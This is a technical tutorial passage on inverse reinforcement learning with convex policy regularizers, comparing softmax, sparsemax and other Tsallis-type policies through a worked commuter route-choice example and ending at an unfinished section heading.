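# Inverse reinforcement learning with general policy regularizers: Tsallis entropy, KL to a reference policy and other convex choices

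## What does a policy regularizer do in inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number for each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. For many tasks, specifying the reward is the hard part. Few drivers could put a number on how they trade time against stress and fuel, though any of them can show it by driving. An IRL algorithm looks for a reward that would explain such demonstrations. That reward can then help to predict what the driver will do, or to train a machine on the same task.

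Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. People vary their choices and make mistakes, so a model in which the demonstrator always takes the best action fits real data badly. In the best-known alternative, the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, measured by Shannon entropy. More generally, the demonstrator maximizes reward minus a convex function of the action probabilities, called a policy regularizer. Tsallis entropy, a divergence from some habitual policy and many other functions can replace Shannon entropy. The choice of regularizer changes the behaviour that a given reward produces, so it also changes the reward inferred from the demonstrations.

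### Markov decision processes, with a commuter

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law P(s′|s,a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a commuter who drives to work, the states are junctions and the actions are the roads out of each junction. The transitions are mostly certain, though a bridge is occasionally closed. The reward is minus the trouble of the road just driven. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much.

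A policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, and the action value is the reward of one action plus the discounted value of what follows it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Suppose the commuter has three routes out of the home junction, with action values 1, 0.5 and −1. Without a regularizer, the optimal policy is to take the first route every morning.

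The occupancy measure μ(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, scaled by 1 − γ so that it sums to one. The expected discounted reward is then the weighted sum Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a), divided by 1 − γ. Dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s gives π(a|s), so μ determines the policy in every state that the agent visits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) formulates the inverse problem as finding the rewards r that make the demonstrator's μ the best available.

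### What behaviour leaves open

The oldest version of the problem is to find any reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal, and this condition is too weak. If the reward of every road is zero, every route has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the commuter's. The same is true of any other constant reward c, since the return is c/(1 − γ) under every policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the all-zero reward as its example of a degenerate solution.

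Even after constant rewards are excluded, many informative rewards fit the same behaviour. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) lists this as a separate difficulty and traces both to Ng and Russell (2000). *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes in its overview of inverse optimization that this ambiguity is common to all attempts to infer objectives from decisions. Early algorithms used a further rule to pick one reward, such as the one under which the demonstrated behaviour beats all alternatives by the widest margin. Ziebart and colleagues object that if the demonstrator is imperfect, there may be no reward that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the rest.

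One family of equivalent rewards exists in every MDP. Potential shaping takes any function φ of the state and adds its current value minus its discounted expected value at the next state:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + φ(s) − γ E[φ(s′)]

Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs, and only the starting state remains:

Σₜ γᵗ (φ(sₜ) − γ φ(sₜ₊₁)) = φ(s₀)

Every policy's expected return therefore rises by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. If φ is 2 at the commuter's home junction and 0 elsewhere, shaping adds 2 to the reward for every road out of home and subtracts 2γ from the reward for every road that leads back. The three action values become 3, 2.5 and 1. The gaps between them stay the same, so watching the commuter on these roads, however long, cannot reveal the change. If φ has the same value k everywhere, shaping adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, so adding a constant to a reward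 is a special case of shaping.

### Reward plus Shannon entropy

Ziebart and colleagues used a statistical approach to the ambiguity. They described each path by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over paths whose average counts match the demonstrator's. Of the many distributions that do, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference that the counts do not require. Under this distribution, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the weights that make the feature counts match serve as the reward weights. This formula is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes, but for random outcomes they needed an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

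The later version, maximum causal entropy, counts the entropy of the agent's choices at each state but not the entropy of chance events. Equivalently, it models the demonstrator as maximizing the discounted sum of reward plus τ times the Shannon entropy of the policy at each visited state. The result is a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). With τ = 1, the commuter takes the three routes on about 57%, 35% and 8% of mornings.

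The action values in that expression include the entropy of future choices. This matters in an example from Ziebart and colleagues, where three equally good paths lead from A to B and two of them share their first road. A softmax over ordinary action values splits evenly at the first junction, so the lone path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third, as does a softmax over regularized action values. With τ = 1 and no discounting, the shared road is worth log 2 more than the lone one because it leads to a choice between two equally good paths, and the softmax turns that difference into odds of two to one.

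The first large test of the maximum entropy model used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely path overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance. A model of ordinary action values reached 77.7% at best, a margin-based method 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route 72.4%. The differences were statistically significant, but the lead over the action-value model was only about one percentage point. None of the other methods used a different policy regularizer, so the test is no evidence that Shannon entropy is the right one.

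### The general objective

Replacing Shannon entropy by an arbitrary convex function Ω gives the objective of a regularized MDP:

J(r,π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − τ Ω(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

A policy regularizer Ω adds a penalty at each visited state that depends on the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions there. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) calls this a regularization cost at each stage. For Shannon entropy, Ω(p) is Σ p log p, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. The regularizer strength τ sets how much the penalty counts relative to reward. At τ = 0 the agent optimizes only reward, and as τ grows its behaviour depends less on reward.

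In reinforcement learning, engineers add policy regularizers to improve exploration or stabilize training, and may choose whichever works best. In inverse reinforcement learning, the regularizer Ω is a hypothesis about the demonstrator that may be false.

The regularizer reduces the reward the agent earns. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) shows that the loss is at most τ(U − L)/(1 − γ), where U and L are the largest and smallest values that Ω can take. For a single choice among three actions with Shannon entropy and τ = 1, this bound is log 3, about 1.10. The softmax commuter averages 0.67 and the best route gives 1, so the loss is 0.33.

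What IRL gains in return is a unique optimal policy, provided that Ω is strictly convex, meaning that the regularizer at a mixture of two different distributions is always below the mixture of its values at each. The value of a state in a regularized MDP is the best balance available there between expected action value and regularizer:

V(s) = maxₚ { Σₐ p(a) Q(s,a) − τ Ω(p) }

Each set of action values has only one best distribution over actions. If two different distributions both reached this maximum, their even mixture would have an expected action value equal to the average of theirs, because that term is linear, and a value of Ω below their average, because Ω is strictly convex. The mixture would then exceed the maximum, which is impossible. The action values are also unique, because recomputing V from itself shrinks the difference between any two candidate value functions by a factor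 of γ, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. An ordinary MDP also has unique optimal values, but its objective is linear in p, so several policies can be optimal when actions tie.

The same conclusion holds in terms of occupancy measures. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a strictly convex regularizer of the policy is also strictly convex as a function of the occupancy measure, after Jeon and colleagues had cautioned that it might not be. Planning therefore means maximizing a function with a single peak over a convex set, and most later proofs about identifiability rely on this.

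With a unique optimum, the constant reward stops being a universal answer. If every action earns the same, the agent can only minimize Ω, and for Shannon entropy the one policy that does so is the uniform one. Jeon and colleagues state the inverse problem as a search for the reward that maximizes

J(r,π_E) − max_π J(r,π)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The difference is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for r. Take the softmax commuter and treat the choice of route as a single decision. The true values (1, 0.5, −1) score zero. The all-zero reward scores the entropy of the commuter's choices, 0.88, minus the highest possible entropy, 1.10, or about −0.21, and so drops out. Without the entropy term it would have scored zero too. A constant reward remains a solution only for a demonstrator who really does choose uniformly, and there it is a sensible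 one.

Potential shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged when a policy regularizer is added. The regularizer depends on the policy and not on the reward, so shaping adds the same amount, φ(s₀), to every policy's objective and preserves their ranking. Geist and colleagues stated this without a written proof, which Jeon and colleagues supplied. The claim by Geist and colleagues that regularized IRL is no longer ill-posed therefore needs qualification. Regularization gives each reward a single optimal policy, but, as they acknowledge, many rewards still lead to the same policy. Shaping is the only remaining ambiguity under Shannon entropy, but may not be under other regularizers.

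Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum entropy model in 2008, and Ziebart's 2010 work gave it the causal form and the softmax solution. In 2018 Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replaced Shannon entropy with a Tsallis entropy because, when there are many actions, a softmax policy puts noticeable probability on ones that experts never take. For planning, *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017), by Neu, Jonsson and Gómez, had brought several algorithms into one framework for agents that maximize average reward. Geist and colleagues did the same in 2019 for discounted reward and any strongly convex regularizer, and included a page on the inverse problem in an appendix. Jeon and colleagues developed a practical method from that page in 2020. Shannon entropy remains a common choice; *Inferring Transferable Rewards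 via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it with the softmax policy.

### Penalties on the reward

Many imitation algorithms contain a second term that also goes by the name of regularization. Lee and colleagues, following a formulation by Ho and Ermon from 2016, write both into one objective. With costs turned into rewards, the algorithm chooses r to maximize, and π to minimize,

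E_demonstrator[r] − E_π[r] + τ Ω(π) − ψ(r)

where Ω(π) abbreviates the discounted sum of the policy regularizer over visited states. The function ψ is a penalty on the reward. It makes some candidate rewards more expensive than others in the search, and leaves the demonstrator's assumed response to any given reward as it was. Lee and colleagues show that, once the algorithm has optimized over rewards, ψ becomes a measure of the distance between the learner's feature counts and the demonstrator's. A particular ψ yields the adversarial method, in which a classifier learns to tell the two apart.

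Such penalties date back to the maximum entropy model. The training procedure of Ziebart and colleagues in effect penalizes the absolute size of the reward weights, which guards against noise in the feature counts. Such a penalty can also select one reward among many that differ only by shaping, but this choice is a convention, and there is no more reason to think the selected reward is the demonstrator's own than any of the others.

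Reward regularizers and policy regularizers are easy to confuse, especially when both use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the divergence may appear as a penalty between a learned distribution over rewards and a prior one, and the demonstrator still follows a softmax policy. A KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and a reference policy is a policy regularizer, and it directly changes the predicted behaviour. The commuter's third route shows the difference. If the commuter never takes it in a thousand mornings, a reward penalty can make its estimated value less extreme, but the softmax still gives the route a positive probability for any finite reward. Under the Tsallis entropy that Lee and colleagues use, the values (1, 0.5, −1) are enough to give it a probability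 of exactly zero.

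## How does each regularizer turn action values into action probabilities?

The commuter's zero probability for the third route comes from the maximization that defines a state's value in a regularized MDP. The convex conjugate of Ω gives both the maximum and the policy that attains it.

### The convex conjugate

For any list x with one number per action, the convex conjugate is the largest attainable value of expected x minus Ω:

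Ω*(x) = maxₚ { Σₐ p(a) x(a) − Ω(p) }

At τ = 1, the value of a state is therefore Ω*(Q(s,·)), where Q(s,·) is the list of all action values in s. For other values of τ, taking τ outside the braces gives V(s) = τ Ω*(Q(s,·)/τ). *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) builds τ into Ω* instead, so formulas can look different across papers and still describe the same policy.

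The conjugate Ω*(x) is in effect a smoothed maximum of the action values. For Shannon entropy, it is log Σ exp x(a). The commuter's values (1, 0.5, −1) give 1.555, made up of an expected action value of 0.67 and an entropy of 0.88. This is more than the largest action value, 1. Geist and colleagues show that Ω*(x) always lies between max x − U and max x − L, where L and U are the smallest and largest values of Ω. For these values, with Shannon entropy and three actions, that range runs from 1 to 2.10.

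The gradient of this rounded maximum is the optimal policy:

π(·|s) = ∇Ω*(Q(s,·)/τ)

To see why, let p be the best distribution for values x, and change the values to y. An agent that kept p would get Ω*(x) + Σ p(a)(y(a) − x(a)). The best distribution for y does at least as well, so Ω* never falls below the plane that touches it at x and has slopes p(a). If the best distribution is unique, Ω* is smooth and its gradient at x must equal p. Suppose the value of the commuter's second route rises from 0.5 to 0.51. Under Shannon entropy, the conjugate rises by 0.0035, which is the 0.01 increase times 0.35, the probability of the second route.

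Adding a constant to Ω lowers the conjugate by the same amount but does not change the conjugate's gradient. Geist and colleagues give the example of Σ p log p + log n for n actions, which is the KL divergence from the uniform policy. The optimal policy is still softmax. Values from papers that use different constants are therefore not directly comparable, even when the policies are the same.

### The regularized Bellman equation

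Putting the conjugate together with the definition of the action value gives the regularized Bellman equation:

V(s) = τ Ω*(Q(s,·)/τ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The regularized Bellman equation uses the conjugate Ω* where the ordinary Bellman equation uses a maximum. The same substitution works in learning algorithms. For example, *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with Ω* when updating the agent's estimates of Q from experience.

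Recomputing V with this equation shrinks the gap between any two candidates by a factor of γ. Geist and colleagues prove this contraction from two properties of the conjugate, whose value is V(s). Raising some of the action values never lowers V(s), and adding a constant c to all of them raises V(s) by exactly c. Suppose two candidates V₁ and V₂ differ by at most d in every state. Discounting keeps the action values computed from them within γd of each other, so by the two properties the new V₁ exceeds the new V₂ by at most γd in every state. Swapping the candidates gives the same bound in the other direction. With γ = 0.9, 66 rounds reduce an error of 10 to below 0.01.

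The factor γ in this contraction comes from the discounting inside Q. Adding a constant to every action value changes the conjugate Ω* by that same constant, so it is misleading that Dam and colleagues list the contraction as a property of Ω* itself.

Suppose (1, 0.5, −1) are the rewards of a single morning, and every route leads back to the same junction the next day. The future then adds the same amount, γV, to each action value, so at τ = 1, V = Ω*(1, 0.5, −1) + γV. With γ = 0.9 and Shannon entropy, V is 1.555/0.1 = 15.55. Without a regularizer, it would be 10. Each action value is about 14 higher than its reward, but the gaps between the action values are the same as those between the rewards, so the policy doesn't change.

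For larger problems, Geist and colleagues adapt a standard planning method. It alternates between computing the policy ∇Ω*(Q/τ) from the current values and updating the values m times under that policy. The method is value iteration when m = 1 and policy iteration when m is unlimited. Planning with an unusual regularizer is thus no harder in principle than planning with Shannon entropy if the gradient of the conjugate is easy to compute.

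### From first-order conditions to softmax

At a single state, the problem is to maximize Σ p(a)Q(a) − τΩ(p) over probabilities that are not negative and sum to one. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. Every action with positive probability must therefore have the same marginal return, and no unused action may have a higher one:

Q(a) − τ ∂Ω/∂p(a) = λ if p(a) > 0
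Q(a) − τ ∂Ω/∂p(a) ≤ λ if p(a) = 0

The normalizer λ takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Because Ω is convex, any p that meets these conditions is optimal. In *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) derive the policies this way for regularizers of the form Ω(p) = −Σ p(a) φ(p(a)), where φ is a bonus that shrinks as an action becomes more probable. They also prove that each list of action values has exactly one valid λ.

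For Shannon entropy, the derivative of p log p is log p + 1. Solving the first condition for p(a) gives

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) · exp(−λ/τ − 1)

The second factor is the same for every action, so dividing by the sum cancels it and leaves the softmax policy. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as p(a) approaches zero, so an action with probability zero cannot satisfy the second condition. A KL divergence from a reference policy only multiplies each exponential by the reference probability of that action.

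### One normalization for Tsallis entropy

Papers multiply Tsallis entropy by different constants, and the constant matters because it changes the strength of the regularizer. From here on, the Tsallis regularizer with index q > 0 is

Ω_q(p) = (Σₐ p(a)^q − 1) / (q(q − 1))

As q approaches 1, the Tsallis regularizer converges to Σ p log p, the Shannon case. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) therefore treats the Tsallis entropies as one continuous family that includes Shannon entropy. At q = 2, the formula gives ½(Σ p² − 1), the regularizer Lee and colleagues use.

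The other common form is k(Σ p^q − 1)/(q − 1), where k is a free constant. Lee and colleagues set k = ½ at q = 2, while Jeon and colleagues leave k open and use k = 1 in one of their illustrations. A strength τ with k = 1 corresponds to qτ in the formula above, so the same τ is twice as strong as in that formula at q = 2 and half as strong at q = ½. Comparing two papers at τ = 1 therefore requires checking k first.

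### Sparsemax

At q = 2 the derivative of Ω with respect to p(a) is just p(a), and the first-order conditions become

p(a) = max{ (Q(a) − λ)/τ, 0 }

This is the sparsemax policy. The normalizer λ is now a threshold. Actions with values at or below λ get probability zero, and the others get probability in proportion to how far their values exceed it. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced the function for classifiers and attention mechanisms, where the inputs are scores for labels or positions instead of action values.

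To find λ, one has to know which actions have positive probability, a set known as the support. If the support consists of the i best actions, then their probabilities sum to one when

λᵢ = (Q₁ + … + Qᵢ − τ)/i

where Q₁ is the largest action value, Q₂ the next largest, and so on. The i-th action belongs in the support if its value exceeds this threshold, which after rearranging is the test that Lee and colleagues give in terms of Q/τ:

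τ + i Qᵢ > Q₁ + … + Qᵢ

The algorithm sorts the actions from best to worst, finds the largest i that passes the test and computes the threshold from the first i actions. The best action always passes, so the commuter's best route does. The second route also passes, because 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 is more than 1.5. The third fails, because 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2 is less than 0.5. The threshold is therefore (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25, and the policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

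The value of the state also has a closed form. Adding over the support K only, it is

V = (1/2τ) Σ_K (Q(a)² − λ²) + τ/2

which comes to 1.0625 for the commuter. Neither this number nor the policy depends on exactly how bad the third route is. If its value were −100, or 0.2, the answer would be the same, because the route would still be below the threshold. The conjugate is flat in that direction, and its slope there, the route's probability, is zero. Under softmax, any change in the third route's value changes all three probabilities.

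### Other Tsallis indices

For a general index above 1, the derivative of the regularizer is p^(q−1)/(q − 1), and the policy is

p(a) = max{ (q − 1)(Q(a) − λ)/τ, 0 }^(1/(q−1))

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) calls this family entmax, defines it as the maximizer of expected score plus Tsallis entropy, and applies it to models that turn one sequence into another. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) highlights q = 1.5 as a case between softmax and sparsemax. At q = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so an action's probability rises smoothly from zero as its value passes the threshold, without sparsemax's kink. With this q and τ = 1, the commuter's policy is (0.674, 0.326, 0).

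The normalizer, λ, is the hard part to compute. Jeon and colleagues knew of closed-form policies only for q = 1, 2 and infinity. At infinity the regularizer vanishes and the policy chooses only the best action. There is also a closed form for q = 1.5 once the support is known, because λ is then a root of a quadratic equation. For most other indices, a computer has to search for λ. The search is fairly easy because the total probability falls steadily as λ rises. A program can use bisection, starting with one value of λ that is too low and one that is too high, and halving the interval until the total is close enough to one.

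Below q = 1 the formula changes character. At q = ½ the regularizer is 4(1 − Σ √p(a)) and its derivative is −2/√p(a). The first-order condition then makes each probability an inverse square:

p(a) = 4τ² / (λ − Q(a))²

Here λ must be above every action value, so it is not a threshold, and every action gets some probability. For three actions, clearing the fractions leaves a polynomial of degree six in λ, so it is more practical to search for λ numerically. The best action's probability is at most 1, so the search can start at λ = Q₁ + 2τ. That probability is also at least 1/n, the average over n actions, so the search can end at λ = Q₁ + 2τ√n. For the commuter at τ = 1, these limits are 3 and 4.46. The solution is λ ≈ 3.88, which gives a policy of about (0.482, 0.350, 0.168). With the constant k = 1, which halves the strength at this index, the policy would be (0.597, 0.311, 0.092).

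The inverse square also declines much more slowly than the exponential. If the third route's value fell from −1 to −10, the commuter would take it on about one morning in 96,000 under softmax, but about one in 46 with q = ½.

### Steepness

Whether a regularizer allows zero probabilities depends on how its derivative behaves as a probability approaches zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a regularizer steep if the size of its gradient grows without bound as any action's probability approaches zero. An optimal policy under a steep regularizer gives every action positive probability. When an action's probability is close enough to zero, raising it slightly reduces the penalty by more than it lowers the expected value, however large the action's finite disadvantage in value.

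A Tsallis regularizer can give an action zero probability only when q is above 1. In that case the term p^(q−1)/(q − 1) in the derivative goes to zero along with p, so a large enough disadvantage in value can exclude an action. At q = 1 the derivative contains log p instead, and below 1 the exponent and denominator of p^(q−1)/(q − 1) are both negative, so in both cases the derivative falls without limit as p goes to zero. Li and colleagues give an equivalent test for their class of regularizers. If the derivative of xφ(x) is infinite at zero, every action has positive probability, and if it is finite, some actions get zero probability once τ is small enough. Steepness also affects whether observed behaviour can determine the reward, as a later section explains.

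When q is above 1, some actions can get zero probability, but this doesn't always happen. The best action gets all the probability only if its value exceeds the second best by at least τ/(q − 1). This gap is τ at q = 2 but 100τ at q = 1.01, so values of q slightly above 1 give policies close to softmax in practice. In the commuter example with τ = 1, the third route keeps some probability until q reaches about 1.42.

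Li and colleagues prove that adding any positive amount of a steep regularizer to one that allows zero probabilities makes the mixture steep, so every action gets a positive probability. Adding a little Shannon entropy to the q = 2 regularizer would therefore give the commuter's third route a positive probability again, though perhaps a tiny one.

### Exponential, cosine and sine regularizers

Regularizers other than Tsallis entropies can also give some actions zero probability. Li and colleagues found several by looking for differentiable functions φ that never increase, equal zero at 1 and make xφ(x) strictly concave. Besides the Tsallis form, they propose an exponential family, b − x^k b^x with k ≥ 0 and b > 1, and two trigonometric ones, cos(θx) − cos θ and sin θ − sin(θx), with θ between 0 and π/2. In all three, the derivative of xφ(x) is finite at zero, so these regularizers are not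 steep. Li and colleagues wanted reinforcement learning policies that spread over several good actions and ignore bad ones, and they do not claim that any of these regularizers describes human choice.

In the commuter example at τ = 1, two of the functions from their experiments give similar results: the cosine bonus cos(πx/2) gives about (0.58, 0.42, 0), and the exponential bonus e − eˣ gives about (0.56, 0.44, 0). Both exclude the third route, as sparsemax does, but they split the probability between the other two more evenly than softmax does. The ratio of the first route's probability to the second's is 1.65 with softmax, about 1.4 with the cosine, and 3 with sparsemax. So a regularizer can exclude poor actions without giving good ones very different probabilities.

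Li and colleagues also tested how strong each regularizer can be before every action gets positive probability, using a random MDP with 50 states and 10 actions and a grid world with 81 states. At very large strengths, every action had positive probability under all the regularizers. The cosine still gave some actions zero probability at strengths where the others no longer did, because its derivative is almost flat near zero. With ten actions, raising one action's probability from 0 to 0.1 changes the marginal penalty by about 0.04τ under the cosine, 0.10τ under the q = 2 regularizer and 0.22τ under the exponential. An action with a slightly lower value can therefore get zero probability under the cosine but positive probability under the other two.

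### What the strength changes

Under sparsemax, the regularizer strength τ determines how many actions the agent uses as well as how evenly it uses them. By the support test, the commuter starts using the second route when τ + 1 > 1.5, which means τ > 0.5, and the third when τ − 3 > 0.5, which means τ > 3.5. For τ between 0.5 and 3.5, the first route's probability is 0.5 + 0.25/τ.

| τ | Softmax (q = 1) | Sparsemax (q = 2) | Tsallis q = ½ |
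|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.721, 0.265, 0.013) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.597, 0.311, 0.092) |
| 1 | (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.482, 0.350, 0.168) |
| 2 | (0.466, 0.363, 0.171) | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | (0.411, 0.353, 0.236) |
| 5 | (0.388, 0.351, 0.260) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.365, 0.344, 0.291) |

All three policies approach one third for each route as τ grows. Li and colleagues prove this limit for the regularizers in their class that allow zero probabilities. They also prove that, under these regularizers, the support shrinks to one action per state as τ approaches zero. The second result requires that no actions tie for best, since two actions with identical consequences have equal probabilities at any τ.

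A lower index makes the commuter's policy more even at each strength in the table, but no single change of τ turns one column into another. At τ = 5, for example, sparsemax gives the first route a probability of 0.5. Softmax can match that with a strength of about 1.6, but softmax then gives the third route about 0.14, compared with 0.1 under sparsemax. If a policy gives the third route zero probability, softmax cannot match it at any positive strength.

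The regularizers also differ in how quickly the loss in reward shrinks as τ falls. Geist and colleagues prove a bound on this loss that is proportional to τ for every regularizer. For Shannon entropy, this bound is far too loose when τ is small. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, at a rate that depends on the problem. In the commuter's single choice, the softmax policy loses 0.33 at τ = 1, 0.16 at τ = 0.5 and only about 0.003 at τ = 0.1. Sparsemax loses 0.125 at τ = 1 and nothing once τ is 0.5 or less. The q = ½ policy, whose probabilities decline slowly, still loses about 0.056 at τ = 0.1.

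The bonus that a regularizer adds to a state's value also depends on the number of actions. With n equally good actions, the Shannon bonus is τ log n, which grows without limit as actions are added, while the q = 2 bonus is ½τ(1 − 1/n), which stays below τ/2. Li and colleagues use this difference to derive a tighter bound on how far Tsallis regularization with q above 1 can move the value of a state. At q = ½ the bonus is 4τ(√n − 1), which grows faster than the logarithm. With τ = 1, a hundred equally good roads out of a junction would add 4.6 to its value under Shannon entropy, 0.495 under the q = 2 regularizer and 36 at q = ½. In a sequential problem, these bonuses enter the action values of earlier choices, so the regularizer affects which junctions the agent heads for as well as how it chooses there.

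## What does each regularizer assume about why a demonstrator makes mistakes?

A regularized demonstrator sometimes takes an action that is not the best one available. The regularizer determines how often this happens and how the frequency depends on the value lost. An observer sees only these frequencies, and quite different explanations of the demonstrator's reasoning can fit them, including some in which the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

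### How quickly costly errors become rare

Consider two roads whose values differ by a gap d. Under Shannon entropy, the odds of taking the better road are exp(d/τ) to 1, so every extra τ of cost multiplies the odds by e. For a Tsallis index q below 1, the inverse square found for q = ½ generalizes, and the worse road, with value Q, has probability

p = ((1 − q)(λ − Q)/τ)^(−1/(1 − q))

For large gaps, this is a power law. As q approaches zero, the exponent approaches −1 and the regularizer approaches −Σ log p(a), apart from a constant. For q above 1, the worse road gets probability zero once the gap reaches τ/(q − 1). At τ = 1, the worse road's probability is as follows.

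| Gap | Logarithmic (q → 0) | Tsallis q = ½ | Shannon (q = 1) | Tsallis q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.413 | 0.378 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.220 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.080 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.00005 | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by its gap gives the average loss from that error. Under Shannon entropy the loss peaks at about 0.28, for a gap near 1.3, and is below 0.001 at a gap of 10, so the demonstrator makes many small mistakes and almost no large ones. With q = 2 the loss never exceeds 0.125, while with q = ½ it is still 0.28 at a gap of 10. Under the logarithmic regularizer the loss keeps rising towards τ as the gap grows, so the demonstrator loses more on average from a disastrous road than from a mildly bad one.

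These differences are large when an observer draws inferences from rare events. Suppose the commuter takes the worse of two roads on one morning in a thousand. At τ = 1, the inferred gap between the roads is about 1 under q = 2, 6.9 under Shannon entropy, 61 under q = ½ and 999 under the logarithmic regularizer.

### Adding an action

The regularizers also differ in how a new option affects the choice between old ones. Suppose the commuter has two roads worth 1 and 0.5, with τ = 1. Softmax gives odds of about 1.65 to 1 for the better road, and sparsemax gives (0.75, 0.25), or 3 to 1. If a third road worth 0.5 opens, the softmax odds between the first two stay the same, but the sparsemax policy becomes (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which raises the odds to 4 to 1. Under Tsallis entropy with q = ½, the new road lowers the odds from about 1.42 to 1.34.

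To see why, write the regularizer as a sum of one cost per action, Ω(p) = Σ c(p(a)), and subtract the first-order conditions of two actions that both have positive probability. The normalizer λ cancels:

c′(p(a)) − c′(p(b)) = (Q(a) − Q(b))/τ

The right side does not depend on which other options are available. For Shannon entropy, c′ is a logarithm, so the ratio of the two probabilities is fixed. For sparsemax, c′(p) is p, so their difference is fixed, here at 0.5. When a new road lowers both probabilities by the same amount, the ratio of the larger to the smaller rises.

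If there are ten roads worth 0.5 and one worth 1, softmax takes the best road on only 14% of mornings, and sparsemax takes it on 55%. As the number of mediocre roads grows, softmax's share falls toward zero and sparsemax's toward one half. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the softmax problem in programs that assemble candidate proteins and molecules piece by piece, where an exponentially large number of mediocre candidates can crowd out one excellent candidate under Shannon regularization.

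Under softmax, the odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) gives the corresponding condition, Ordinal IIA, for all additive regularizers, which apply one cost function c to every action in every set of options. Ordinal IIA requires an increasing function f for which the ratio f(p(a))/f(p(b)) is the same in every set containing both a and b. By the equation above, f(p) = exp(c′(p)) meets this requirement. If every option has positive probability and the data include all sets of two and three options, choices satisfy Ordinal IIA exactly when some steep additive regularizer generates them.

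An equivalent axiom, Acyclicity, depends only on which probabilities are larger. It implies a single ranking of options, so if one road is more popular than another at one junction, it is more popular wherever both are available. It also implies a single ranking of sets by how strongly they compete with any given option, and the two rankings must agree with each other. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a person picks x over z with probability 0.575, y over z with probability 0.525 and x over y with probability 0.525. When all three are available, the person picks x, y and z with probabilities 0.475, 0.425 and 0.1. Each ranking is consistent on its own, but no additive regularizer fits. The person is as likely to pick y from all three as z from the pair x and z (0.425), and as likely to pick x from all three as z from the pair y and z (0.475). Under an additive regularizer, equal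 probabilities imply equal marginal costs, so these two equalities would make x over z exactly as likely as y over z, which contradicts the probabilities of 0.575 and 0.525. For regularizers that allow zero probabilities, a weaker axiom that ignores ties at zero and one replaces Acyclicity.

Additive regularizers treat every new option as fully separate. Suppose the third road is just the other lane of the second. One would expect the best road to keep its share, but the share drops from 62% to 45% under softmax and from 75% to 67% under sparsemax. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) raises a related objection to existing models of choice between two options, including the one by Fudenberg and colleagues. These models ignore how differentiated the options are, and they impose strong transitivity: if a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often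 as the larger of those two rates. The model proposed in *Moderate Utility* lets the degree of differentiation vary from pair to pair.

### Random shocks to utility

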